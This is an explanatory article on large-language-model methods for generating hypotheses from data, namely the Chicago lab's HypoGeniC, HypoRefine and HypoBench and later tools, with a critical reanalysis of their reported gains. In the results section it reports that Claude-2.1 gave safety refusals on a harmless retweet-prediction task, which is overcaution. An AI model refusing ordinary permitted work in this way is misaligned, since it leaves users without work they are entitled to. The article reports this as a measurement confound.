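# Hypothesis generation with large language models at the Chicago Human+AI Lab

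## How do the lab's methods get a language model to propose hypotheses?

Hypothesis generation is the step in research where someone proposes an explanation for a pattern they have observed. Since 2024, the Chicago Human+AI Lab has published methods for doing part of this step with large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chenhao Tan, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Chicago, leads the lab. It describes its goal as building "the best AI for humans", partly through models that can discover insights in data.

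Most of the research is in three works. *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HypoGeniC, an algorithm that generates hypotheses from labelled examples alone. Later that year, *Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added findings from published papers. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing such methods.

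### Hypotheses and where they come from

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) call science "curiously asymmetric" because researchers have elaborate rules for testing hypotheses with data, statistics and formal models, but very few for coming up with them. Hypotheses arise "off stage", through intuition and inspiration. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that coming up with a hypothesis is empirical too, because a hunch comes from patterns that a person has noticed in remembered cases. If so, a machine that finds patterns could help.

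Their own procedure provided such help without a language model. They trained an image model to predict, from a defendant's mug shot, whether a judge would jail that person before trial. They then generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in the predicted risk of detention, and paid participants to describe the difference. Participants first named how well-groomed the face looked and, in a second round, how heavy it was. The algorithm found the pattern, but people had to name it. A language model can write the description itself, and Zhou and colleagues, who open their paper with the same asymmetry, set out to use that ability.

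In *HypoBench*, Liu and colleagues define hypothesis generation as producing natural-language explanations of observed phenomena, such as explaining observations of planets and moons with "planets orbit the sun." *HypoBench* separates hypothesis generation from research ideation, which proposes new projects or methods, mostly by reading existing papers. Suggesting an alternative to the transformer, the standard design of language models, would be ideation. People often confuse the two, but they have different standards for success. A new research idea has to differ from earlier work, while an explanation first has to fit the facts and can be useful without being new, as when it tells a rejected applicant why a college turned them down. Liu and colleagues therefore put explanatory power ahead of novelty.

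In the lab's work, a hypothesis is a plain-language sentence that links a feature of the data to an outcome. For example, HypoGeniC used hotel reviews to produce the hypothesis that reviews mentioning a special occasion, such as a wedding or a birthday, are more likely to be truthful.

All the methods depend on the same measure of how good a hypothesis is. The researchers put the hypothesis into a language model's prompt, have the model predict the labels of examples whose true labels they already know, and count the correct answers. For the hotel reviews, the model reads one hypothesis and one review and must answer "truthful" or "deceptive". A program can compute this score thousands of times without an expert's help.

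Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on both the hypothesis and the model's skill in applying it. In one of their tests, the correct rule was that customers buy shoes matching their shirt. Mixtral, an open model from the company Mistral, wrote down that rule but sometimes chose a random colour for the sake of "variety". A good hypothesis can therefore get a poor score. Even a high score shows only that a feature goes along with an outcome, not that it causes the outcome.

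### HypoGeniC step by step

HypoGeniC (short for Hypothesis Generation in Context) works through the training examples one at a time and keeps a hypothesis bank, a limited list that it ranks and revises. Zhou and colleagues chose this over the simpler approach of putting all the examples into one long prompt and asking for explanations. They doubted that models could make good use of so much material at once, and they wanted a way to discard bad hypotheses along the way. The procedure runs as follows with a bank of 20 hypotheses.

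1. The model reads 10 labelled examples and proposes the first hypotheses.
2. The algorithm takes a training example and selects the k hypotheses with the highest rewards, where k is 10. The model predicts the example's label once with each of them.
3. The algorithm compares the predictions with the true label and updates the reward of each hypothesis it has just tested.
4. If enough of the tested hypotheses gave the wrong answer, the example goes into the wrong-example pool.
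5. Once the pool holds 10 examples, the model reads them and proposes 5 new hypotheses. The algorithm then empties the pool.
6. The new hypotheses join the old ones, and the algorithm keeps the 20 with the highest rewards.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the training examples run out. With 200 training examples and 10 hypotheses tested on each, a run requires about 2,000 predictions. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, an experiment cost $2.05 and took an hour and a half on average.

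The wrong-example pool directs the search. The model writes new hypotheses only from cases where the current bank fails, because examples the bank already explains provide little new information. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the task of predicting which of two tweets by the same author on the same subject got more retweets. The leading hypothesis in their illustration, with a reward of 0.71, is that tweets containing commands such as "RT this" do better. A pair of basketball tweets, one of which names the players Melo and Kobe, goes into the pool. The model then uses the pool to write a new hypothesis, that tweets naming particular people, places or organisations get more retweets, which enters the bank with a reward of 0.83.

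The number of failures needed to send an example to the pool rises steadily during training, so the bank changes often at first and less often later. When Zhou and colleagues first score a new hypothesis, they test it on the 10 initial examples as well as the pool, because the pool has only 10 examples and the model has just read them to write the hypothesis. This makes the comparison with older hypotheses fairer, though the sample is still small.

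### The reward

Ranking hypotheses by accuracy alone would favour lucky ones. It would also bury a good hypothesis that happened to fail its first few tests, since the algorithm would stop selecting it. The reward corrects for this by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

reward = accuracy + α · √(log t / n)

Here n is the number of examples on which the algorithm has tested the hypothesis, t is the number of training examples it has visited so far, and α, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.5, controls the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm tests a hypothesis on more examples, and it grows slowly while the hypothesis isn't tested.

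An example with invented numbers shows how the bonus affects the ranking. Suppose t = 100. The first hypothesis has been right on 28 of 40 examples, an accuracy of 0.70. Its bonus is 0.5 × √(4.61 / 40), or about 0.17, so its reward is about 0.87. The second has been right on 3 of 5 examples, an accuracy of 0.60, but its bonus is about 0.48 and its reward about 1.08. The algorithm therefore tries the second hypothesis first, because it ranks higher despite its lower accuracy. If the second hypothesis then fails on the next five examples, its accuracy drops to 0.30 and its reward to about 0.64, well below the first's.

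The formula comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) and machines that might turn out to pay better (exploration). An upper confidence bound rule chooses the machine whose average payout could plausibly be highest, given what the gambler knows about it. In UCB1, the version in Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer's *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), each machine's index is its average payout plus √(2 ln n / n_j), where n is the total number of plays and n_j the number of plays on that machine. Zhou and colleagues cite a different 2002 paper by Auer, but the structure is the same, with each hypothesis as a machine and each training example as a play. With α = 0.5, HypoGeniC's exploration bonus (the square-root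 term) is a little over a third of the size of UCB1's.

Auer and colleagues proved that under UCB1 the gambler's expected loss from playing inferior machines grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. Their proof assumes a fixed set of machines and a gambler who plays one at a time. Zhou and colleagues point out that HypoGeniC tests several hypotheses on each example and keeps adding new ones. They offer no corresponding guarantee, so the bandit rule is best read here as a sensible heuristic.

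The bonus also affects which hypotheses the algorithm prunes from the bank, because pruning uses the full reward, including the bonus. At t = 100, a new hypothesis with 20 tests has a bonus of about 0.24, while one with 100 tests has about 0.11. The new hypothesis can therefore replace an older one whose measured accuracy is up to 13 percentage points higher. This may be desirable early in a search, but it is a risk near the end, when few examples remain to test the new hypothesis.

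### From a bank to a prediction

During training the model applies each hypothesis alone, which saves computation but puts narrow hypotheses at a disadvantage. The one about weddings and birthdays is irrelevant to most hotel reviews, yet the model must still give an answer for every review. Hypotheses in the bank can also conflict. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried four strategies for hypothesis-based inference, the step that makes the final predictions on new examples.

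The simplest inference strategy puts only the hypothesis with the best training accuracy into the prompt. In "filter and weighted vote", the model first judges which of the top hypotheses are relevant to the new example, then makes a prediction with each relevant one. Each prediction counts as a vote weighted by its hypothesis's training accuracy. In the two adaptive strategies, the model is given several hypotheses, each with training examples on which it worked, and applies only the hypothesis whose set of examples is most like the new example. Single-step adaptive inference does this in one long prompt, while two-step adaptive inference uses one prompt to choose the hypothesis and a second to apply it.

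Several hypotheses in a bank may be paraphrases of each other, so the adaptive strategies first remove near-duplicates. The program records which training examples each hypothesis predicts correctly and treats two hypotheses as similar if their records overlap heavily, regardless of wording. It then picks the most accurate set in which no two hypotheses are too similar.

For *Literature Meets Data*, Liu and colleagues replaced these strategies with a simpler one. The model receives all 20 hypotheses in the bank and reasons step by step about which apply before it answers.

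### Adding what published papers report

Liu and colleagues wanted to combine data with published research, because hypotheses drawn only from data may fit the quirks of one dataset, while those drawn only from research may not fit the dataset at all. They began by building a bank of hypotheses from papers alone.

Liu and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar by hand and collected up to 10 papers. A language model summarised each paper, leaving out the technical details and focusing on a practical question, such as what helps a person decide whether a review is truthful. A model then wrote hypotheses from the summaries, with instructions to rely on the reported findings and not to overuse its own knowledge. Some of that knowledge still entered the hypotheses. Those from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, were often too short to apply, so for three of the four kinds of task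 the researchers had the model add concrete illustrations from its general training. Users of the lab's software, ChicagoHAI's *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, still have to choose the papers themselves and supply the PDFs.

HypoRefine adds these summaries to HypoGeniC's loop. The model writes the first hypotheses from both the initial examples and the paper summaries. After that, whenever the wrong-example pool fills up, the model proposes new hypotheses and revises them over six rounds. It uses the wrong examples in odd rounds and the summaries in even rounds, so the last revision is always based on the literature. The instructions allow the model to change even the topic of a hypothesis if the examples or summaries support a different one. The revised hypotheses then compete for a place in the bank under the same reward as before.

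Liu and colleagues illustrate the result with three hypotheses about hotel reviews, all based on the idea that honest reviewers give a "balanced perspective". The first comes from the literature, the second from the data, and the third from HypoRefine.

| Method | Sign of a truthful review | Sign of a deceptive review |
|---|---|---|
| Literature only | A balanced perspective | Overly promotional, or biased towards a competitor |
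| HypoGeniC | A balanced perspective that covers good and bad aspects of the stay | All praise or all complaint, without nuance |
| HypoRefine | Good and bad aspects with specific examples, such as a fantastic location but broken air conditioning | Extreme praise or complaint with nothing on the other side, such as "This is the best hotel ever!", possibly to manipulate readers' emotions |

The refined version is easier to apply because it describes what balanced and unbalanced text looks like, and it offers a reason for the pattern. Liu and colleagues also credit it with incorporating the point about competitors from the literature, but it mentions manipulation without mentioning competitors, so the more specific claim is lost. The refined version also combines several ideas, so if it predicts well, one cannot tell from the score whether balance or concrete detail is responsible.

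Even with revision, the reward counts only success on the training data, so a finding from the literature that holds widely can lose its place to a hypothesis that fits this particular dataset more closely. Liu and colleagues saw this happen and devised the union method to prevent it. They generate two banks separately, one from the literature and one with either HypoGeniC or HypoRefine. The final bank of 20 takes the 10 hypotheses with the best training accuracy from the data-driven bank and fills the remaining places at random from the literature bank. They draw at random because ranking the literature-based hypotheses by accuracy would bring back the bias that the method is meant to remove.

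Before the merger, the program removes repeats from each bank. A language model compares every pair of hypotheses within a bank and records whether one implies the other. The program then goes through the hypotheses from most to least accurate, keeping each one only if it does not duplicate one already kept. Because this check runs on each bank separately, the same idea can still take up two of the 20 places in the final list, once from a paper and once from the data, as the two simpler "balanced perspective" hypotheses could.

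## How well do the hypotheses predict real data?

Hypotheses from HypoGeniC usually help a language model predict real outcomes better than a few solved examples do. But the published averages overstate the gains, partly because they are based on the best of several results.

### Reviews, headlines and tweets

Zhou and colleagues tested HypoGeniC with three models from 2023, all far weaker than current ones: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, Anthropic's Claude-2.1 and Mixtral. One of the four tasks is the artificial task of matching shoes to shirts. The other three use real data, and each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

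The review task mixes 800 genuine reviews of 20 Chicago hotels with 800 fakes written by paid online workers. People tell them apart about as well as chance. The headline task uses data from the website Upworthy, which showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. The model must pick the headline that got more clicks. The tweet task is the retweet comparison described earlier.

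For each task, Zhou and colleagues drew 200 training and 300 test examples. They compared HypoGeniC with few-shot prompting, which used three solved examples. They also fine-tuned two smaller models, RoBERTa and Llama-2-7B, adjusting their internal weights to fit the training examples. Fine-tuned models don't explain their answers, but their results indicate how much there is to learn from the data.

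Across the three language models, HypoGeniC beat few-shot prompting by an average of 31.7 percentage points on shoe sales, 13.9 on reviews, 3.3 on headlines and 24.9 on tweets. The table shows percentage accuracy on the real data.

| Model | Method | Reviews | Headlines | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-2.1 | Few-shot | 51.0 | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude-2.1 | HypoGeniC | 75.3 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Mixtral | Few-shot | 56.3 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
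| Mixtral | HypoGeniC | 68.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Few-shot | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | HypoGeniC | 60.7 | 63.7 | 61.0 |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned on 200 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned on 1,000 | 91.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuned on 200 | 88.7 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuned on 1,000 | 92.3 | 60.0 | 51.3 |

Most of the gain on tweets arises because the few-shot prompts triggered safety refusals from Claude-2.1, which got almost nothing right as a result. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the gain. Without Claude-2.1, the average gain is 6.5 points, from a 14-point gain with Mixtral and a 1-point loss with GPT-3.5-turbo.

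With 300 test examples, a score near 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. HypoGeniC scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons on real data. Zhou and colleagues report four of those gains as significant, on reviews and tweets with both Claude-2.1 and Mixtral. They also report the 5-point gain on headlines with Mixtral as significant at a looser 90% level. However, a standard test that treats the two scores as independent gives that gain a p-value of about 0.2, so a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the methods were equally good.

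The scores are also the best that Zhou and colleagues found across five training-set sizes, two bank sizes and four inference strategies, or up to 40 combinations. Choosing the best of many noisy scores usually overstates accuracy. A separate breakdown of the review task, which appears to use 200 training examples throughout, has lower best scores: 70.0% for Claude-2.1, 63.0% for Mixtral and 57.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Using these scores reduces the average gain on reviews from 13.9 to 9.3 points.

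Zhou and colleagues also measured what the update loop contributes by testing the initial hypotheses alone. The loop added an average of 5.8 points on reviews, 8.1 on headlines and 7.0 on tweets. The gain on reviews was similar for all three models. On headlines and tweets, GPT-3.5-turbo's initial hypotheses did worse than guessing because the training examples didn't fit in its prompt. With the other two models, the loop added only about 2.3 points on headlines and 2.5 on tweets.

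With 200 examples, HypoGeniC beat the fine-tuned models by 11 to 13 points on headlines and tweets, but those models performed at chance level. RoBERTa did much better with 1,000 examples. Compared with those RoBERTa scores, HypoGeniC's best scores are 3.7 points higher on headlines and 0.7 higher on tweets, while its average over the three language models is 1.8 points higher on headlines and 0.1 lower on tweets. Matching RoBERTa with a fifth of the data is still useful where labels are expensive. On reviews, the fine-tuned models clearly did better, even with 200 examples. Zhou and colleagues suspect that individual words are strong clues in this dataset and that fine-tuned models learn these clues more easily.

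Zhou and colleagues also calculated how accurate the model would be if it could look back and pick the best hypothesis in the bank for each question. The accuracy was 88.6% on reviews, 84.1% on headlines and 88.0% on tweets. They take this as a sign of good hypotheses, but the result is less impressive than it looks. With two possible answers, three random guesses would include a correct one 87.5% of the time, and the larger banks held 20 hypotheses.

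### New reviews and other models

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the hypotheses from the Chicago reviews hold more widely by applying them to reviews from four cities and different websites. Using these hypotheses, Claude-2.1 reached 74.7% accuracy, against 73.0% for RoBERTa and 78.7% for Llama-2-7B, both fine-tuned on 200 Chicago reviews. The lead over RoBERTa is too small to mean much. The change in accuracy is more informative, because the fine-tuned models lost 10 or 11 points on the new reviews, while the best HypoGeniC score rose slightly with all three language models. More training data still helped more than hypotheses did. Fine-tuned on 1,000 reviews, RoBERTa reached 79.7% on the new reviews and Llama-2-7B 88.7%.

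The gain in robustness depended on the inference strategy. Single-step adaptive inference, which puts training examples into the final prompt, scored 1.7 to 8.3 points lower on the new reviews. Zhou and colleagues think the Chicago training examples misled the models.

The new four-city reviews are also more like the Chicago ones than they might seem. Liu and colleagues, who used both collections, say they follow the same procedure. A hypothesis about weddings and birthdays may therefore describe how people write when paid to imagine a hotel stay. Neither test shows whether it would detect fake reviews by a hotel owner, who could easily mention a wedding.

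Hypotheses also transfer between models. On the Chicago reviews, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 57.3% with its own hypotheses, while Claude-2.1 scored 75.3% with those same hypotheses and 67.3% with its own. Accuracy on this task depended more on which model applied the hypotheses than on which model wrote them. Claude-2.1 scored at least 67.3% and GPT-3.5-turbo at most 60.7%, whichever model's hypotheses they used.

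### Claims of novelty

Zhou and colleagues compared 26 findings from the generated hypotheses with published studies of the same datasets. Twelve matched earlier work, including the finding that fake reviews use more superlatives. The researchers labelled the other 14 novel, including the findings that truthful reviews mention the purpose of the trip, humorous headlines get more clicks, and tweets with statistics get more retweets.

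"Novel" here means that a Google Scholar search found no study of that dataset reporting the pattern. The pattern may already be familiar to people in the field. For example, few editors would be surprised that funny headlines attract readers.

One of HypoGeniC's hypotheses, that mentions of past experiences or future travel plans are a sign of truthfulness, conflicts with earlier research. A 2011 study of the hotel reviews associated the word "future" with fakes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that counting the word mixed up its different meanings, since a reviewer might also write about never returning "in the future". That is plausible, but they didn't check how the reviews use the word.

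Zhou and colleagues also answer two objections. One is that the models may have seen these old datasets during training. They reply that the models can't simply be recalling the answers, because they do poorly without hypotheses, and that the novel patterns weren't in the literature. This is good evidence that the models didn't memorise the labels, but a model may still draw on general knowledge about what makes people click, with little help from the 200 examples.

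The other objection is that some gains in accuracy aren't significant. Zhou and colleagues answer that the value lies in the hypotheses themselves, and that models apply them imperfectly. Both points are fair, but accuracy was the main evidence that the hypotheses were good. Where accuracy doesn't improve, a novel hypothesis has little support beyond sounding plausible. Zhou and colleagues don't report testing each hypothesis separately on new data.

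### What published findings add

In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu and colleagues used newer models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, and made out-of-distribution accuracy their main measure. They tested five datasets:

- hotel reviews, with training on Chicago and testing on the four-city collection;
- two sets of stories, one mixing human stories with GPT-4o-mini's and the other with Llama's, where the test uses stories from the model that was absent in training;
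- pairs of texts, where the task is to pick the more persuasive one, with test pairs drawn from a different source;
- Reddit posts that show stress or don't, with training on forums about anxiety, trauma and domestic violence and testing on forums about relationships and homelessness.

Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that combining literature and data beats few-shot prompting by 8.97 points, literature alone by 15.75 and HypoGeniC by 3.37. The comparison with HypoGeniC matters most here because it isolates what the literature adds. But the "combined" method is three methods: HypoRefine, the union of literature with HypoGeniC, and the union of literature with HypoRefine. The 3.37 figure uses whichever of the three had the best test score for each dataset and model. Averaging their results separately for each method changes the comparison.

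| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Average | Difference from HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 67.9 | 74.3 | 71.1 | −5.6 |
| HypoGeniC | 76.8 | 76.5 | 76.7 | – |
| HypoRefine | 72.7 | 74.5 | 73.6 | −3.1 |
| Literature and HypoGeniC | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 | +1.9 |
| Literature and HypoRefine | 72.9 | 73.5 | 73.2 | −3.5 |
| Best of the three each time | 79.8 | 80.3 | 80.1 | +3.4 |

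A researcher with a new problem has to choose a method before seeing the test scores. Always choosing the union of literature and HypoGeniC would have raised the score by about 1.9 points over HypoGeniC alone, and always choosing HypoRefine would have lowered it by about 3.1.

Even the 1.9 points come almost entirely from two large gains. The union gained 11.7 points on hotel reviews with Llama and 7.7 on persuasion with GPT-4o-mini. Across the other eight combinations of model and dataset, the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

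HypoRefine averages 13.6 points below HypoGeniC on the two datasets that involve AI-written stories, but 3.9 points above it on the other three. Liu and colleagues suggest that research on detecting AI text offers few clues that a reader could apply, so revising good hypotheses to fit it makes them worse. Hypotheses based on the literature alone score close to chance on the stories, which supports this explanation.

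In another of their experiments, which used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, HypoRefine beat HypoGeniC on both story datasets, by 2.3 and 11.0 points. Over all five datasets, HypoRefine was about 2.7 points ahead of HypoGeniC, while the union of literature and HypoGeniC was 0.4 behind. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the model, and poor literature can't be the whole reason for the failure.

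The wording of the prompts matters too. When Liu and colleagues paraphrased their prompts in three ways, some scores rose or fell sharply, but they call the method robust because average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. With GPT-4o-mini, the union of literature and HypoGeniC scored 83.0% on one of the story datasets with the original prompts, but 49.0% with one of the paraphrases. Its average over the five datasets fell from 78.5% to between 70.4% and 76.1%. With Llama-3.1-70B, the average stayed between 78.2% and 80.5%.

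Liu and colleagues report significance tests against few-shot prompting, based on five random seeds (numbers that control chance variation in a program). They used the seeds only when applying the hypotheses, so the tests don't measure how much the results would change if the model wrote a new set of hypotheses. That could be the larger source of variation.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini for hypotheses about persuasive writing without giving it any examples or papers. The model scored 86.1% with these hypotheses and 82.2% with HypoGeniC's, so on that dataset its general knowledge helped more than what HypoGeniC learned from the examples. On the stories, accuracy was close to chance with hypotheses from general knowledge and far higher with HypoGeniC's.

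### Later methods and statistical tests

The accuracy of a whole bank of hypotheses is weak evidence about any one of them. A hypothesis may describe a pattern that is a fluke, or one that is real but doesn't cause the outcome. Later methods are meant to address these problems.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method designed to address the problem that a prompt has room for only a few examples. The method turns every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then re-expresses each embedding with a few active features out of many. These features often match recognisable ideas, such as mentioning surprise. A regression selects the features that predict the outcome across the whole dataset, and a language model then describes each selected feature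 in words.

A description may not match its feature exactly, so Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much less predictive the description can be. They measure predictive power by the separation score, which is the average outcome for texts with the feature minus the average for texts without it. If 60% of headlines that mention surprise win and 45% of the others do, the score is 0.15. The description's score is at least the feature's score minus an error term. For features that appear in few texts, the error is roughly the larger of two shares: the share of texts with the feature that the description doesn't fit, and the share of texts fitting the description that lack the feature. If the feature's score is 0.15, an error of 0.05 guarantees the description a score of at least 0.10, but an error of 0.20 doesn't guarantee any predictive power because the lower limit falls below zero.

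On headlines, congressional speeches and restaurant reviews, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were statistically significant, while three other methods each produced at most 24 significant hypotheses. HypotheSAEs was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods based on language models.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, which runs statistical tests as part of its search for hypotheses. One language-model agent proposes a hypothesis. Another turns it into a measurable feature, chooses other variables to control for, and writes and runs a statistical test. The first agent then revises the hypothesis based on the result. ExperiGen accepts a hypothesis only if it passes a threshold made stricter to account for the number of attempts.

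Sengupta and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks from *HypoBench*, the Chicago lab's benchmark. The table gives average accuracy when GPT-4o applies the hypotheses. Few-shot prompting here includes step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| ExperiGen | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| HypoGeniC | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| Few-shot | 72.7 | 75.8 |
| HypotheSAEs | 69.9 | 69.6 |

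ExperiGen leads HypoGeniC by 4.3 points in-distribution and 5.7 out-of-distribution. HypoGeniC leads few-shot prompting by 4.0 points in-distribution but only 0.3 out-of-distribution, and when the open model Qwen3-32B applies the hypotheses, it trails few-shot prompting by 0.1 and 2.7 points respectively. Much of the advantage that Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 therefore disappears with newer models that reason before they answer. HypotheSAEs does worst, possibly because these datasets are small. On 40,000 congressional speeches, it beat HypoGeniC 73.9% to 72.6%, while ExperiGen reached 79.4%.

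The speeches also show that a statistically significant pattern can be misleading. HypotheSAEs linked the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" to Republican speakers, with a p-value below 0.001. But most uses of the phrase come from the majority party, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When ExperiGen controlled for the session, the effect disappeared, and in sessions with a Democratic majority it reversed. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods.

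ExperiGen relies on a language model to identify the right variable to control for. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) presents a method in which the researcher names it instead. Their example is national parks, which can look like a partisan topic in political speech only because public land is unevenly spread across the states. The method, an extension of HypotheSAEs, looks for differences that hold within groups, such as bills on the same topic. They tested it on artificial collections of bill summaries with known differences. When the relevant topics were rare, it scored 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 for recovering those differences, against 0.23 for the version that ignores groups. Only a second version of their method could recover differences that reversed between groups. Both versions require the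 researcher to suspect in advance which variable might be misleading.

Controlling for known variables can't establish a cause, because an unknown one may be responsible. Even the Upworthy data, which came from experiments, can't show which words matter, because the headlines in a pair differ in many ways and readers also saw images that Zhou and colleagues didn't have.

Sengupta and colleagues worked with a large consumer brand to directly test the causal effect of a design based on ExperiGen's hypothesis that sign-up forms work better when they are centred and have a soft shadow. They split the website's traffic at random between the existing design and the new one. The new design got 15,100 sign-ups, and the existing one got 3,400. This is strong evidence that the new design caused more people to sign up on that site, but it doesn't show whether the position or the shadow was responsible,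 because the new design combined them.

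## Do the methods find the true rule when it is known?

When researchers build a known rule into artificial data, HypoGeniC usually finds the features that matter but often gets their effects wrong. Newer models have the same weakness on harder tests.

Accuracy on real data can't show whether a method has found the true rule, because nobody knows the full explanation of why one headline gets more clicks than another. On the real tasks in *HypoBench*, the best combination of model and method averaged 76.0% accuracy in-distribution, while a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached 84.7%. The hypotheses may have missed important patterns, or the fine-tuned model may have used clues too small and numerous to put into a sentence. Liu and colleagues built artificial datasets with known rules partly because real data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

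### Planting a rule

*HypoBench* has 194 datasets on seven real and five synthetic subjects. Most of the real subjects appear in the lab's earlier papers. In a new one, the model must tell from a paper's abstract whether the paper was in the top or bottom tenth of its group for citations. Many of the synthetic datasets cover the same subject at different levels of difficulty.

In the election data, the task is to predict from a tweet how its author will vote. A language model wrote three labels: likely Democratic voter, likely Republican voter, and likely third-party voter or abstainer. It also wrote four tweet templates, each with blanks for an endorsement, a policy stance, partisan language and a reaction to a political event. For each blank, it wrote five phrases, such as "champions gun rights". Filling every template with every combination of phrases gives 4 × 5⁴ = 2,500 tweets.

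A logistic regression then sets the label of each tweet. This formula adds up a weight for every feature present and converts the totals into a probability for each label. A program translates the weights into the true hypotheses, which state the labels that each phrase makes most and least likely. The weights are random, so supporting gun rights could be a sign of a Democratic voter.

The college admission data instead use a decision tree, a series of questions about the applicant. The model receives details such as grades, publications and recommendation letters, and the rule might be that the college admits students with an A in maths and at least two publications.

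Liu and colleagues can make the rule harder to find in five ways:

- **Number of features:** they vary how many details each example contains, from 1 to 20.
- **Interaction depth:** they make the rule combine up to four conditions.
- **Noise:** they flip up to 30% of the outcomes at random.
- **Distractors:** they add up to 10 irrelevant details.
- **Subtlety:** they work the features into natural sentences instead of listing them.

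### The hypothesis discovery rate

The main score for the synthetic data is the hypothesis discovery rate (HDR):

HDR = feature discovery rate × relationship correctness

The feature discovery rate is the share of the true features that appear in the generated hypotheses. Relationship correctness measures how well the hypotheses describe the effects of those features. GPT-4o compares the generated hypotheses with the true ones and scores each relationship from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

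Suppose five features affect admission and a method finds four of them. Its feature discovery rate is then 0.8. If GPT-4o scores the four relationships 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, relationship correctness is their average, 0.75. The HDR is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

A high feature discovery rate is easy to get. If the college admits students with high maths scores, a hypothesis that the college rejects them still counts as finding the feature, although it scores 0 for the relationship. A bank of 20 hypotheses can also mention almost every detail in an application.

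Hypotheses can also earn partial credit. If the true rule requires an A in maths and two publications, a hypothesis that names only the A scores 0.5. So an HDR of 40% doesn't mean that a method found 40% of the true hypotheses, although the abstract of *HypoBench* describes the score that way.

HDR measures recall, the share of the true rule that a method finds. It doesn't measure precision, the share of the method's hypotheses that are true. In the example above, 16 more hypotheses about irrelevant hobbies would leave the HDR at 0.6, but a scientist would waste time testing them. False hypotheses are common in practice, as the data scientists' review for Sengupta and colleagues showed.

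Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgements against those of two people on 100 pairs of hypotheses. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between GPT-4o and the people was 0.71 for features and 0.64 for relationships, compared with 0.80 and 0.86 between the two people. About 22% of GPT-4o's relationship scores were more than one step away from the human consensus, so a single score is unreliable. Averages over many datasets are more reliable, unless the errors tend to go in one direction.

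### Results on artificial data

Liu and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason before answering. The table shows HypoGeniC's HDR with two of the four.

| Difficulty | DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest rules | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Added noise | 40.0% | 36.2% |
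| Added distractors | 38.3% | 41.7% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning makes it particularly sensitive to noise, because its score fell the most. But its score also started highest, and the two models ended with similar scores.

Combining two conditions didn't make the rules harder to find, and Llama's score rose from 87.5% to 100%. With three or four conditions, all the scores fell sharply, and the best model reached only 38.8% with four.

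Scores on the simplest rules varied by subject, so the 93.8% doesn't apply to all of them. DeepSeek scored 100% on the easiest admission and shoe-sales data, but no model scored above 66.7% on the easiest election data or 48.3% on the easiest personality data, where the task is to predict a person's type from a text.

The next table averages the results over the four models and all difficulty settings. Single-step generation gives a model some labelled examples and prompts it once for hypotheses. Iterative refinement then has the model revise those hypotheses using the examples they got wrong.

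| Method | Feature discovery rate | Relationship correctness | HDR | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypoGeniC | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 48.9% |
| Single-step generation | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 42.6% |
| Iterative refinement | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 41.1% |
| General knowledge, no examples | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 37.1% |

HypoGeniC is clearly the best of these methods. It mentions almost every true feature, so it loses nearly all of its points by describing the effects incorrectly or incompletely. Iterative refinement has the same HDR as hypotheses written without any data, so feedback from incorrectly predicted examples isn't enough by itself to improve HDR. In addition to using this feedback, HypoGeniC makes new hypotheses compete with its best earlier ones.

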